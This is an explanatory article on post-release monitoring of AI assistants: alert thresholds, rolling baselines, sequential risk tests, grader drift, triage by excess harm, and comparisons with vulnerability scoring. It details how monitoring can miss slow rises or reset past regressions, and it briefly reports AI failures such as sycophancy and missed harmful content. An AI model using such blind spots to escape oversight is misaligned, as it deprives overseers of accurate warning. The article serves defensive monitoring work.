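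By November METR had much greater access to Anthropic, but the evidence was still hard to interpret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so outside readers can see METR's conclusions about the risk but not most of the evidence behind them.

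## Alerts and dashboards after release

A release decision relies on evidence collected beforehand, but a model's failure rate can change afterwards even if the model doesn't. Users ask new kinds of questions, and the documents and tools the model uses change. A monitoring dashboard tracks failure rates in real use and sends an alert when one crosses an absolute or relative threshold.

### From conversations to alerts

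A dashboard needs a steady supply of graded conversations. People can't read a million of them a week, so another AI model usually does most of the grading. OpenAI, for example, has described AI judges that diagnose misaligned behavior across millions of conversations and quote the evidence.

The team then chooses how to turn those grades into alerts. Arize's *Configure monitors*, a guide to software for monitoring AI applications, describes four settings:

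- The evaluation window is the period each check covers, by default the last 24 hours.
- The frequency is how often the check runs, by default every hour.
- The delay gives late data time to arrive.
- The threshold is either a number the user sets or one the software calculates from past results.

Suppose the example assistant's team grades 10,000 conversations a day and checks the results daily. If the true rate of wrong facts is 1.0%, each day's measured rate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points due to chance.

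The team can compare that figure with an absolute threshold, such as 2%, or with a relative threshold set from a baseline. The baseline can come from a fixed period, such as the first 28 days after release. It can also be a rolling baseline, which the team continually recomputes from a recent period, such as the previous 28 days.

### How software sets automatic thresholds

New Relic's *Anomaly detection* explains how a widely used monitoring product calculates a threshold. The software predicts the next value from one to four weeks of history, giving recent data more weight. It also looks for repeating patterns, such as busy Mondays. It then draws a band around the prediction, with a width the user sets in standard deviations. It sends an alert if the metric stays outside the band for as long as the user has specified.

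A rolling baseline works well for metrics with a regular rhythm. If people ask the assistant more health questions at weekends, unsafe medical advice will rise every Saturday, and the baseline can account for that. But the software also sets wider alert bands for noisy metrics. A failure rate that swings between 0.2% and 1.4% can therefore rise further before triggering an alert than one that stays near 0.8%, even if both do the same harm on average.

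New Relic recommends fixed thresholds for hard capacity limits, for targets a company has promised to meet, and for events that matter every time they happen, such as payment failures. Severe harms from an AI assistant should also have fixed thresholds.

Products also differ in how quickly their baselines adapt. Datadog's *Anomaly Monitor* offers three algorithms. "Basic" follows recent values, "agile" accounts for seasonal patterns and adjusts quickly to a new level, and "robust" keeps its predictions steady through long anomalies. In one Datadog example, a metric behaves abnormally for an hour. Basic and agile soon treat the abnormal level as normal, and agile even flags the return to the old level as an anomaly. Robust avoids this but takes longer to adjust to an intended change.

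### How a rolling baseline absorbs a steady rise

A rolling baseline can miss a steady rise altogether. Suppose a failure rate rises by b every day, with no random variation. If today's rate is x, the rates on the previous n days were x − b, x − 2b, …, x − nb.

1. The average of the numbers from 1 to n is (n + 1)/2, so the baseline is x − b(n + 1)/2. Today's rate is b(n + 1)/2 above it.
2. The sample variance of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/12, so the standard deviation of the previous rates is b√(n(n + 1)/12).
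3. Dividing the first result by the second cancels b and leaves a standard score of √(3(n + 1)/n).

If a failure rate rises by the same amount every day, each new day is 1.76 standard deviations above the mean of the previous 28 days. This score is the same whether the rate rises by 0.001 points a day or by a full point, because a steeper rise increases the standard deviation in proportion. The highest possible score is 2.12, with a two-day baseline, so an alert set at three standard deviations never fires on a steady rise.

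A lower cutoff would catch the rise but cause more false alarms. An older guide, Arize's *Setting Up Monitors*, describes thresholds one standard deviation either side of the mean of 14 daily results. If that window moved forward each day, the steady rise would trigger an alert at 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, but ordinary chance variation would also trigger one on roughly one day in three. Arize's *Configure monitors* guide for conventional machine-learning models now suggests starting at 2.0 to 2.5 standard deviations, which the steady rise doesn't reach.

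The team could instead fix its estimate of the noise at 0.1 points, so that a rise no longer widens the band. The alert would then fire whenever the daily rate was more than 0.3 points above the baseline. If the rate rose by 0.02 points a day, it would on average be 0.29 points above a 28-day baseline (0.02 × 29/2), just below the alert threshold. In a year, that rise would add 7.3 points, taking wrong facts from 1.0% of conversations to 8.3%, or from 10,000 a week to 83,000.

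Real results would vary around that average, and chance would push the daily figure over the cutoff on almost half of all days, so the team would probably notice. A rise half as steep would still add 3.65 points in a year, but it would be easier to miss because it would trigger an alert on only about 6% of days, and each alert might look like a blip.

Software that learns trends can make the problem worse. If the rate follows a straight line and the software extends that line correctly, its prediction for today equals today's rate, and the deviation is zero.

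This table compares the three kinds of reference level for wrong facts, using the fixed noise estimate and leaving out chance variation except where stated:

| What happens | Fixed limit of 2% | First 28 days as reference | Previous 28 days as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 5% from the start | Alerts immediately | No alert | No alert |
| The rate jumps from 1.0% to 1.5% and stays there | No alert | Alerts until someone fixes it | Alerts for 12 days, then stops |
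| The rate rises from 1.0% by 0.01 points a day | Alerts after about 100 days | Alerts after about 30 days | Alerts on about 6% of days, because of chance |

If the software also recalculated the noise every day, the rolling alert for the jump would typically stop after only two days. An alert may therefore stop just because the baseline has caught up.

A percentage rule has the same weakness. WhyLabs' *Monitor Manager Overview* describes a preset alert that fires when a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, moves more than 10% from its average over the previous seven days. If the score started at 0.90 and fell by 0.01 a day, it would always be 0.04 below that average. The alert would not fire until the score had dropped to about 0.36, nearly eight weeks later.

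A fixed reference period avoids this, but it goes out of date as people change how they use the assistant. The team can use both a fixed period and a moving window. Arize's *Best Practices for Monitors* recommends a moving window for catching sudden drift and the original training data for catching gradual drift.

### Alerts for changes in the data

Drift, in that advice, means a change in a model's inputs or outputs, whether or not the model makes more mistakes. A drift alert compares recent questions or answers with a baseline set. Its advantage is speed, because nobody has to grade the answers first. Arize suggests measuring drift instead of performance when correct answers arrive late.

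Drift is an unreliable guide to harm, though. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) found that some obvious changes to images did little damage to the performance of image-recognition models. Of several levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently made the results significantly worse. For a model that read handwritten digits, the only consistently harmful change was slightly shifting the digit, which looks trivial to a person.

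A drift alert can also point to a real increase in failures that the failure rate within one topic would not show. Suppose health questions rise from 10% to 15% of the assistant's conversations during a flu outbreak. The assistant still gives unsafe advice in 8% of those conversations, but unsafe medical advice rises from 0.8% to 1.2% of all conversations. With a million conversations a week, that is 4,000 more cases each week.

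### Checking continually without adding false alarms

A dashboard checks results repeatedly, but an ordinary statistical test keeps its intended false-alarm rate only if the team runs it once. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a test that was recalculated as new data came in, the chance of at least one false alarm quickly exceeded the intended 10%.

One proposed method is a sequential test, which remains valid however often the team checks the data. It tracks risk, meaning the average loss, which for a yes-or-no failure is the failure rate.

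1. Before release, grade a sample of conversations and calculate an upper bound on the original failure rate.
2. After release, grade conversations as they arrive, and keep updating a lower bound on the average failure rate so far. This bound comes from a method that limits the chance of its ever being above the true rate, over the whole monitoring period.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as the lower bound is far enough above the upper bound.

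"Far enough" can mean an additive or a proportional increase:

additive alarm: current lower bound > original upper bound + tolerance

proportional alarm: current lower bound > original upper bound × (1 + tolerance)

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method doesn't require conditions to stay the same after release, but it needs correct grades for at least some of the new conversations.

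Both rules are relative, because both depend on the original failure rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a fixed limit can replace it, for example by raising an alarm when accuracy falls below 80% instead of 5 points below its original level. The rule then becomes:

absolute alarm: current lower bound > fixed limit

The team no longer needs the first step, so it can use the whole 5% allowance for the current bound. These are the highest true failure rates that each rule tolerates:

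| Rule | Original rate of 1% | Original rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, tolerance of 0.5 points | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Proportional, tolerance of 50% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Fixed limit of 2% | 2% | 2% |

The test can be slow to detect a problem that starts late, because it tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose the assistant's rate of wrong facts stays at 1.0% for 300 days and then triples. The average takes another 100 days to reach 1.5%, and the lower bound takes even longer.

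One solution is to start a new test every day and respond to the first that raises an alarm, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test uses a 5% significance level, the average time to a false alarm could be as short as 20 days. To guarantee an average of at least a year, each test would need a level of about 0.27%.

### Using fewer human grades

Human grades are expensive, and collecting them requires someone to read users' conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI pays people to do this. AI grades are cheaper but may be systematically wrong.

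Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the sequential test by combining the two. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated failure rate = AI's rate on conversations without human grades + (human rate − AI's rate on conversations with human grades)

The part in brackets corrects the AI grader's bias. Suppose an AI grader finds wrong facts in 1.6% of 100,000 conversations. In another 2,000 conversations, graded by both the AI and people, the AI finds wrong facts in 1.4% and the people find them in 1.0%. The corrected estimate is 1.6% + (1.0% − 1.4%), or 1.2%. If the AI and the people disagreed on 12 of those 2,000 conversations, the standard error would be about 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the human grades alone. The gain is modest because the correction still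 depends on a few rare failures.

The gains in the researchers' experiments were modest too. They monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one human-graded answer and 15 others at each step. From step 200 they introduced questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500. The original method, which used only human grades, raised one at about step 530.

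A better AI grader led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and at step 509 with the weakest grader tested. In a separate test on images, a problem began at step 600. The combined method detected it at about step 760, and the original method at about step 800. A method that used no human grades after deployment raised no alarm during the test.

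In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A team that wanted to limit that chance to 5% would have to wait longer for a real alarm.

### Too many alerts

A dashboard repeats the problem of many comparisons every day. Suppose the assistant's team runs one daily check for each of its 160 combinations of failure type and language. If nothing is wrong and the results follow a bell curve, a cutoff of two standard deviations produces between three and four false alerts a day, a cutoff of 2.5 produces one a day, and a cutoff of three produces one about every five days. The team has time for three investigations a week, so only the cutoff of three leaves time to investigate real problems.

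Real metrics can be far from normally distributed. In an example from New Relic's documentation, a system's response time spiked to more than 30 standard deviations from its predicted value. New Relic concluded from that metric's history that a cutoff between 10 and 17 standard deviations would work better than the existing cutoff of seven. Teams should therefore test a cutoff on past data instead of relying on the false-alarm rate expected under a normal distribution.

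Raising the cutoff until the number of alerts is manageable has the drawback of making the threshold depend on how many people are available to respond, much like a weekly queue of the worst three failures. Arize advises users to monitor only what matters to them and warns that its automatically created monitors can be noisy. Removing alerts for trivial failures is usually safer than making every alert less sensitive.

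Alerts about individual conversations are harder still to get right when the problem is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others (both invented figures). In a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so 96% of its alerts would be false. OpenAI compares detecting such rare conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

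People then have to read what the detector flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Long runs of harmless cases may also make reviewers less accurate. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) summarize a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people missed a higher proportion of targets when targets were rare.

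Missed cases can be worse than false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said the company was adjusting the thresholds. More than a year after OpenAI introduced parental controls, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the safeguards had not worked as intended. A team that reduces the number of alerts should also check a random sample of unflagged conversations, because alerts can't show what the detector missed.

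### When a new version resets the baseline

When a team releases a new version of an assistant, it has to decide whether to keep the old baseline for its alerts. Suppose the new version gets facts wrong in 1.6% of conversations, up from 1.0%, which adds 6,000 wrong answers a week. If the team keeps the old baseline, the alert fires on the first day. If the team resets it using data from the new version, no alert fires and 1.6% becomes the new baseline.

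Resetting a baseline can also leave the team without a working alert. New Relic can split one metric into separate signals, such as one for each version of a model, but it has to learn each new signal from scratch. Datadog needs at least three weeks of data to learn a weekly pattern, so a team that released a new version every two weeks and reset the baseline each time would never collect enough data.

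Resetting the baseline can still be reasonable, for example when a new version gives much longer answers or serves a different group of users, because the old baseline would trigger alerts that nobody could act on. But the team can keep the old baseline as a second line on the chart until it has explained the change. If it first releases the new version to a randomly chosen tenth of users, it can compare both versions on the same days, which largely removes the effect of changing traffic.

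A fixed limit needs no history, so it keeps working throughout the changeover. New Relic recommends fixed thresholds as a temporary measure for new metrics. For the assistant, a 2% limit on wrong facts wouldn't catch the rise to 1.6%, but it would catch a disastrous release on the first day. The release test is still better for catching smaller declines.

### Graders whose standards shift

What counts as a failure can also change, even if the written definition stays the same. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people tend to widen a category as examples of it become rarer.

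In the first of their seven studies, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began showing some students fewer blue ones. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while students who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't change their standards.

The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they instructed and paid people to stay consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

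The same shift in people who grade an AI assistant could hide progress. Suppose the team cuts rude answers from 1.3% of conversations to 0.3%. Graders who now see little rudeness might start to count curt answers as rude and record a rate of 0.8%. Conversely, if the assistant became much ruder, graders might become more tolerant, and the dashboard would understate how much worse it had become. Even an absolute limit becomes partly relative if graders' standard for a failure depends on what else they have seen recently.

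It's unclear how large this effect would be for AI answers, because Levari and colleagues studied dots, faces and short proposals. Lyu and colleagues point out that the result is the opposite of the usual finding in visual search, where people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. Graders of rare failures could therefore become too strict or too lenient.

Either way, the team can measure the shift by mixing previously graded conversations into each week's work without telling the graders which they are. If graders' verdicts on the old conversations change, their standards have moved. Adding enough old failures to keep the overall share of failures constant might also prevent the shift, since people in the study kept their standards when the examples they were looking for stayed equally common. The team would exclude the old conversations when calculating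 the current failure rate.

### Percentages and people

How a dashboard presents a result also affects what readers can learn from it. If wrong facts rise from 1.0% of conversations to 1.3%, all of these descriptions are accurate:

- The failure rate rose by 30%.
- The failure rate rose by 0.3 percentage points.
- There are 3,000 more failures a week.
- The assistant still avoids wrong facts in 98.7% of conversations.

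The first description shows how much the rate has changed relative to the baseline, but it would also fit a rise from 0.001% to 0.0013%. The last makes the same decline look trivial. A reader needs at least the old rate, the new rate and the number of conversations to judge both the change and its scale. If the team has set a limit, the chart should show that too.

According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns. They weren't yet searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI didn't see how widespread these were. As with the sycophancy update, no threshold could have helped, because OpenAI wasn't measuring the problem.

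By October 2025, OpenAI had estimated how many people showed such signs, and how much an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced responses that didn't fully meet its guidelines. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the percentages into numbers of people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The third row below uses the same total:

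| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The figures count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI called the conversations that raise safety concerns extremely rare, which is true as a share of use, but they involve more than a million people a week.

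The reductions are relative to the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on August 15, 2025. OpenAI didn't publish the remaining failure rate in ordinary use, and readers can't calculate it from the reductions alone. If 20% of responses to people with suicidal plans had previously fallen short, a 65% reduction would leave 7%, and if 2% had fallen short, it would leave 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one response a week, there would be 84,000 poor responses a week in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

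OpenAI did publish failure rates on difficult tests. On its self-harm and suicide test, the share of responses that met its guidelines rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%. Because OpenAI chose cases that were likely to cause failures, the 9% doesn't describe ordinary use. Mental health experts also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The 52% and 65% reductions have different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable.

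The experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was undesired. A very strict limit, such as 0.1%, would therefore mean little unless OpenAI first settled which answers count as failures, perhaps by counting only those that nearly all experts consider dangerous.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but gave no new rates of distress. If the share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed at 0.15%, a dashboard that showed only the percentage would have shown no change, even though the number of people would have grown from 1.2 million to about 1.35 million a week.

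## Combining the two kinds of threshold

A team that uses both fixed limits and relative flags has to decide what to do when they disagree. The example assistant gives unsafe medical advice eight times as often as its limit allows, yet this is the rarest of its eight failure types. The team can check every failure against both thresholds and sort it into one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the team does |
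|---|---|
| Over the limit and an outlier | Fixes the failure or restricts the feature, looking first for a cause specific to that failure |
| Over the limit only | Does the same, just as urgently, but looks first for a cause that several failures share |
| Outlier only | Investigates once the failures over their limits are under control |
| Neither | Keeps measuring, and reads a small random sample of conversations |

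The limit determines whether the team has to act, and the baseline mostly helps the team decide where to look for the cause. A failure that is far more common than the rest probably has its own cause, such as a bug in the code that displays tables. If a failure is over its limit but no more common than the others, the underlying model is more likely to be the cause.

Here is the rule applied to the assistant, using the limits set earlier and counting a median-based score above 3.5 as an outlier:

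| Failure type | Rate ÷ limit | Outlier score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 0.5 | −0.2 | Neither |
| Ignored instruction | 0.6 | 0.7 | Neither |
| Wrong refusal | 0.45 | −0.7 | Neither |
| Made-up citation | 0.55 | 0.2 | Neither |
| Privacy leak | 10 | −0.2 | Over the limit only |
| Rude tone | 0.65 | 1.1 | Neither |
| Unsafe medical advice | 8 | −1.1 | Over the limit only |
| Broken format | 1.5 | 8.8 | Over the limit and an outlier |

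No failure type is currently an outlier that meets its limit, but broken format would become one if the team cut its rate from 3.0% to 1.9%. That is below its 2% limit, but its outlier score would still be 3.8. The team should also apply the rule to important slices, since made-up citations in Swahili are both over the limit and an outlier. For severe failures, the team should treat the rate as over the limit until a large enough test shows otherwise.

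### Why a good comparison can't cancel a breach

Unsafe medical advice has the best outlier score in the table, but it still injures about eight people a week. That number doesn't depend on how common the other seven failures are. A relative result can therefore raise a failure's priority, but it should never lower the priority of a failure that is over its limit.

Combining both results into a single score breaks this rule. If the team added the last two numbers in each row, broken format would score 10.3, privacy leaks 9.8 and unsafe medical advice 6.9, so the team would start with broken format.

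Relative results matter when the team must choose between two versions that both exceed a limit. A new version that gave unsafe medical advice in 0.4% of conversations would still be at four times the 0.1% limit, but blocking it would leave users with the current version, which does so in 0.8% of conversations and would cause about four more injuries a week. The team should either release the better version and keep treating the breach as unresolved, or stop the assistant from answering the riskiest health questions until it meets the limit.

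### Ranking by excess harm

When more failures exceed their limits than the team can fix at once, it can rank them by how much harm they cause beyond the level it agreed to tolerate:

excess harm per week = (failure rate − limit) × interactions per week × chance that a failure causes harm

The chance that unsafe medical advice causes an injury is one in 1,000, as before. The other two chances below are also invented, and the ranking treats a serious privacy harm, such as identity theft, as being as bad as an injury:

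| Failure type | Excess failures a week | Chance of serious harm | Excess harms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe medical advice | 7,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Privacy leak | 9,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 |
| Broken format | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

Ranking by the number of excess failures would reverse the order. Broken format comes last here even though it is the only failure that both thresholds flag.

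The order of the top two is less certain. Privacy leaks would come first if more than about one in 1,290 caused serious harm. Repair times can also change the order. If fixing the medical advice takes three weeks and fixing the leaks takes one, starting with the medical advice allows 39 excess harms before both are fixed (11.5 a week for three weeks, then 4.5 in the fourth). Starting with the leaks allows 32.5. Ranking the failures by weekly excess harm divided by repair time gives the better order.

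A failure can rank low and still be unacceptable. After the team fixes the medical advice, privacy leaks will still be at ten times their limit. If the team treated everything below the top item as acceptable, the limits would in effect depend on its staffing. It should instead keep an issue open for each breached limit, with a named person responsible and a temporary safeguard where possible. If managers decide to tolerate more leaks, they should raise the limit openly and record why.

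### Five checks of a triage scheme

A team can test its triage scheme by feeding it altered results for which it knows the right answer.

1. Triple every failure rate. All eight types should now exceed their limits, up from three, while broken format should remain the only outlier. The excess harm from unsafe medical advice should rise from 7 injuries a week to 23. If the scheme still reports the same number of problems, its limits aren't working.

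2. Add several harmless failure types. The same three failures should remain over their limits, in the same order. The outliers may change, and with twelve trivial failures at 0.1% each, the median method breaks down and flags all eight original types. Calculating the baseline from a fixed list of failure types prevents this.

3. Compare the last five versions with an anchor. Suppose the anchor got facts wrong in 0.3% of conversations, and the next five versions did so in 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. Each step is well within a margin of 0.5 points, but a sound scheme should flag the last version for being 0.7 points worse than the anchor, even though it is only halfway to the 2% limit.

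4. Insert a slow rise. The team copies its past monitoring data and adds 0.01 percentage points a day to the rate of wrong facts. An alert based on a fixed reference period should go off after about a month, well before the rate reaches the 2% limit. A scheme that relies only on a rolling baseline may fail this check.

5. Change the grader while keeping the outputs fixed. The team regrades the same saved answers, so any difference comes from the grader. The scheme should report a change in measurement, not a regression, and recalculate the baseline. The limits need more thought. If a more accurate grader finds rudeness in 2.2% of conversations instead of 1.3%, the assistant hasn't become ruder, but it is over its limit and probably was before.

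### How security teams rank vulnerabilities

Computer security has used both kinds of threshold for years, because organizations learn of more software vulnerabilities than they can fix. In *Ties at the Top* (2026), Martinuz and Ceravolo counted 16,255 entries in the main US vulnerability database for the first three months of 2026, or about 180 a day. Companies fix only about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). But attackers exploit only about 5–7% of vulnerabilities, according to an estimate in Mertens's *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (2026).

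The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity on a fixed scale from 0 to 10, based on how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage that would do. "Fix everything rated 7 or above" is an absolute threshold, because a vulnerability's score doesn't depend on how other vulnerabilities score. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It also gives a percentile, which ranks that probability against those of all published vulnerabilities.

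Romanosky and Jacobs's *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* is the official guidance on the two EPSS numbers from FIRST, the association of security teams behind both systems. It recommends that anyone reporting a single EPSS score use the probability and add the percentile where possible, as in "15.3% (92nd)". In its data from 2022, a probability of 10% was at about the 88th percentile, so it was low in absolute terms but higher than the probabilities for most vulnerabilities. The percentile changes if an organization counts only the vulnerabilities in its own systems, while the probability stays the same. The percentiles would stay the same even if every probability tripled, which is a good reason to put the probability first.

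### Workload and coverage

The developers of EPSS compare triage rules by effort, the share of all vulnerabilities a rule selects, and coverage, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that it catches. These results come from *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by the company that maintains the system:

| Rule | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
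| CVSS of 7 or above, 2022 test | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS version 3 of 8.8% or above, same test | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS of 7 or above, version 4 test | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4 at about the same coverage | 6% | About 75% |

EPSS performed much worse on other data. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) found that the same 8.8% cut-off caught only 48.9% of 90 vulnerabilities that security companies had reported as exploited. A lower cut-off catches more but soon selects too many to manage. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) calculated that a 0.1% cut-off would select nearly a quarter of the year's vulnerabilities. A 10% cut-off would miss half of those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already exploited.

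Martinuz and Ceravolo tested EPSS and CVSS under a fixed workload. They ranked vulnerabilities with each system 30 days after publication, selected the top 5%, and counted how many of those CISA added to its catalog over the next 180 days. For vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 that CISA added, and the CVSS selection included 5. For early 2026, EPSS captured 3 of 11 and CVSS captured 4, but these numbers are too small to show which was better.

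The CVSS results depended heavily on how ties were broken. So many vulnerabilities scored 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. Depending on which tied vulnerabilities were chosen, CVSS could have caught from 3 to 9 in 2025, and from 1 to 5 in early 2026. A coarse severity scale can't rank thousands of dangerous vulnerabilities against each other, though it can separate them from minor ones.

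Both lists missed more than half of the vulnerabilities that CISA later added (21 of 40 in 2025 and 6 of 11 in early 2026). The missed vulnerabilities had fallen outside the top 5% but weren't safe to ignore.

### Combined rules in security

Shimizu and Hashimoto tested a rule with four outcomes of its own. It first selects vulnerabilities that are in CISA's catalog or have an EPSS probability of at least 8.8%, then checks whether their CVSS score is at least 7:

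| Likelihood of exploitation | CVSS of 7 or above | CVSS below 7 |
|---|---|---|
| In CISA's catalog | Critical | Monitor |
| Not in the catalog, EPSS of 8.8% or above | High | Monitor |
| Neither | Defer | Defer |

Selecting every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or above would have put 16,182 of the 28,377 in the study on the urgent list. The combined rule shortened that list by about 95% and still caught 77 of the 90 exploited vulnerabilities. (CISA's catalog alone caught 78 with far fewer false alarms. But the researchers used the catalog as it stood at the end of the study period, so it included attacks that a team could not have known about earlier.)

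The rule's first step caught 85 of the 90. The CVSS check then moved eight of those 85 down to "monitor", even though attackers had exploited all eight. Shimizu and Hashimoto considered most of these downgrades appropriate but thought two might be mistakes. Both steps use fixed cut-offs, but the example shows the risk of letting a reassuring result on one measure override a worrying result on another.

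A relative result can do the same. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, gives an example in *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier*. It adjusts decisions from a separate method that sorts vulnerabilities into "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" and "immediate". If a vulnerability's EPSS percentile is in the bottom quarter, "immediate" becomes "out-of-cycle". CERT/CC stresses that these rules are only an illustration and that it doesn't recommend them. The rules would downgrade the example assistant's unsafe medical advice because it is the rarest of the eight failures. They could also raise the priority of up to half of all vulnerabilities, because half are always above the median, however dangerous they are.

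*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) instead suggests merging the scores into a composite, because the four systems it compared on a model of a power grid's computer network disagreed so much. It also describes an earlier comparison of 600 vulnerabilities in which only five made the top 100 in all four of the systems that comparison tested. But much of this disagreement arises because the systems measure different things. A composite hides whether a vulnerability is severe, likely to attract attackers, or moderately both, and a team may want to respond differently in each case.

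### What a new EPSS version did to old cut-offs

An absolute threshold keeps the same meaning only if the measurement method stays the same. For each version of EPSS, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* calculated the cut-off that best balanced coverage against wasted work. It was 20% for version 1, 16% for version 2 and 36% for version 3.

Version 4 of EPSS, released in March 2025, changed how much work each cut-off produced. Empirical Security's *EPSS* says that the company didn't intend this and that new malware data was the likely cause. Organizations that had promised to fix everything above a certain probability within a set time therefore had a different amount of work, even though their policy hadn't changed.

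Version 5 of EPSS followed on June 15, 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it ranks exploited vulnerabilities better and gives more accurate probabilities. That day, one vulnerability's probability jumped from 0.04% to 0.71%, as cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows. The timing suggests the new version caused the jump, not a change in attackers' behavior. A team with a 0.5% cut-off would have had to deal with that vulnerability for the first time.

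A cut-off based on rank, such as the top 5%, would have kept the workload steady, but it would do so even if attacks became much more common. A better approach is to score the same vulnerabilities with both versions, compare effort and coverage, then decide whether to move the cut-off.

CVSS scores can shift too, because different organizations assign them. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a vulnerability that had a 9.9 from one organization a week after publication. By day 30, their method used an 8.8 from the US database's own analysts, so the vulnerability dropped off the CVSS list. CISA added it to the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities less than three months after publication.

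In 2026, Anthropic advised security teams to fix the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog first, "then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold" (quoted in Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*). O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* describes that threshold as depending on a team's capacity or its risk tolerance. A threshold based on capacity rises whenever more vulnerabilities arrive, while one based on risk tolerance stays the same. In the second case, the backlog shows how many more people the team needs.

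### Arbitrary limits and extra work

One objection to the four-outcome rule is that it is only as good as its limits, which somebody had to choose. Romanosky and Jacobs similarly point out that no cut-off between "high" and "medium" EPSS scores is right for everyone, and that two nearly identical scores can fall on opposite sides of it.

The team can find out how much this matters by changing the limits. If it doubles all eight, only privacy leaks and unsafe medical advice exceed them. If it halves all eight, six failures do. Privacy leaks and unsafe medical advice are over the limit in every case, so the team can start fixing them before settling whether the right number is 0.05% or 0.2%. The exact limit matters for broken format and rude tone, but mistakes there do less harm.

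A more practical objection is that the combined rule creates more work. It gives the team three failures to deal with, while the relative flag alone gave it one. Strict limits also require large tests, and the limits have to be revised as traffic grows. But the two additional failures account for nearly all the excess harm, and they were happening before the team had a rule that could detect them. The combined rule can also save time, because outliers that are within their limits can wait.

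### When one kind of threshold is enough

A relative threshold is enough when nobody will use the result to decide whether the system is acceptable. An engineer choosing topics for extra training data, for example, only needs to know where the assistant is weakest. A team that discovers a new type of failure can also start with a relative threshold alone, as long as it sets a date for agreeing on an absolute one.

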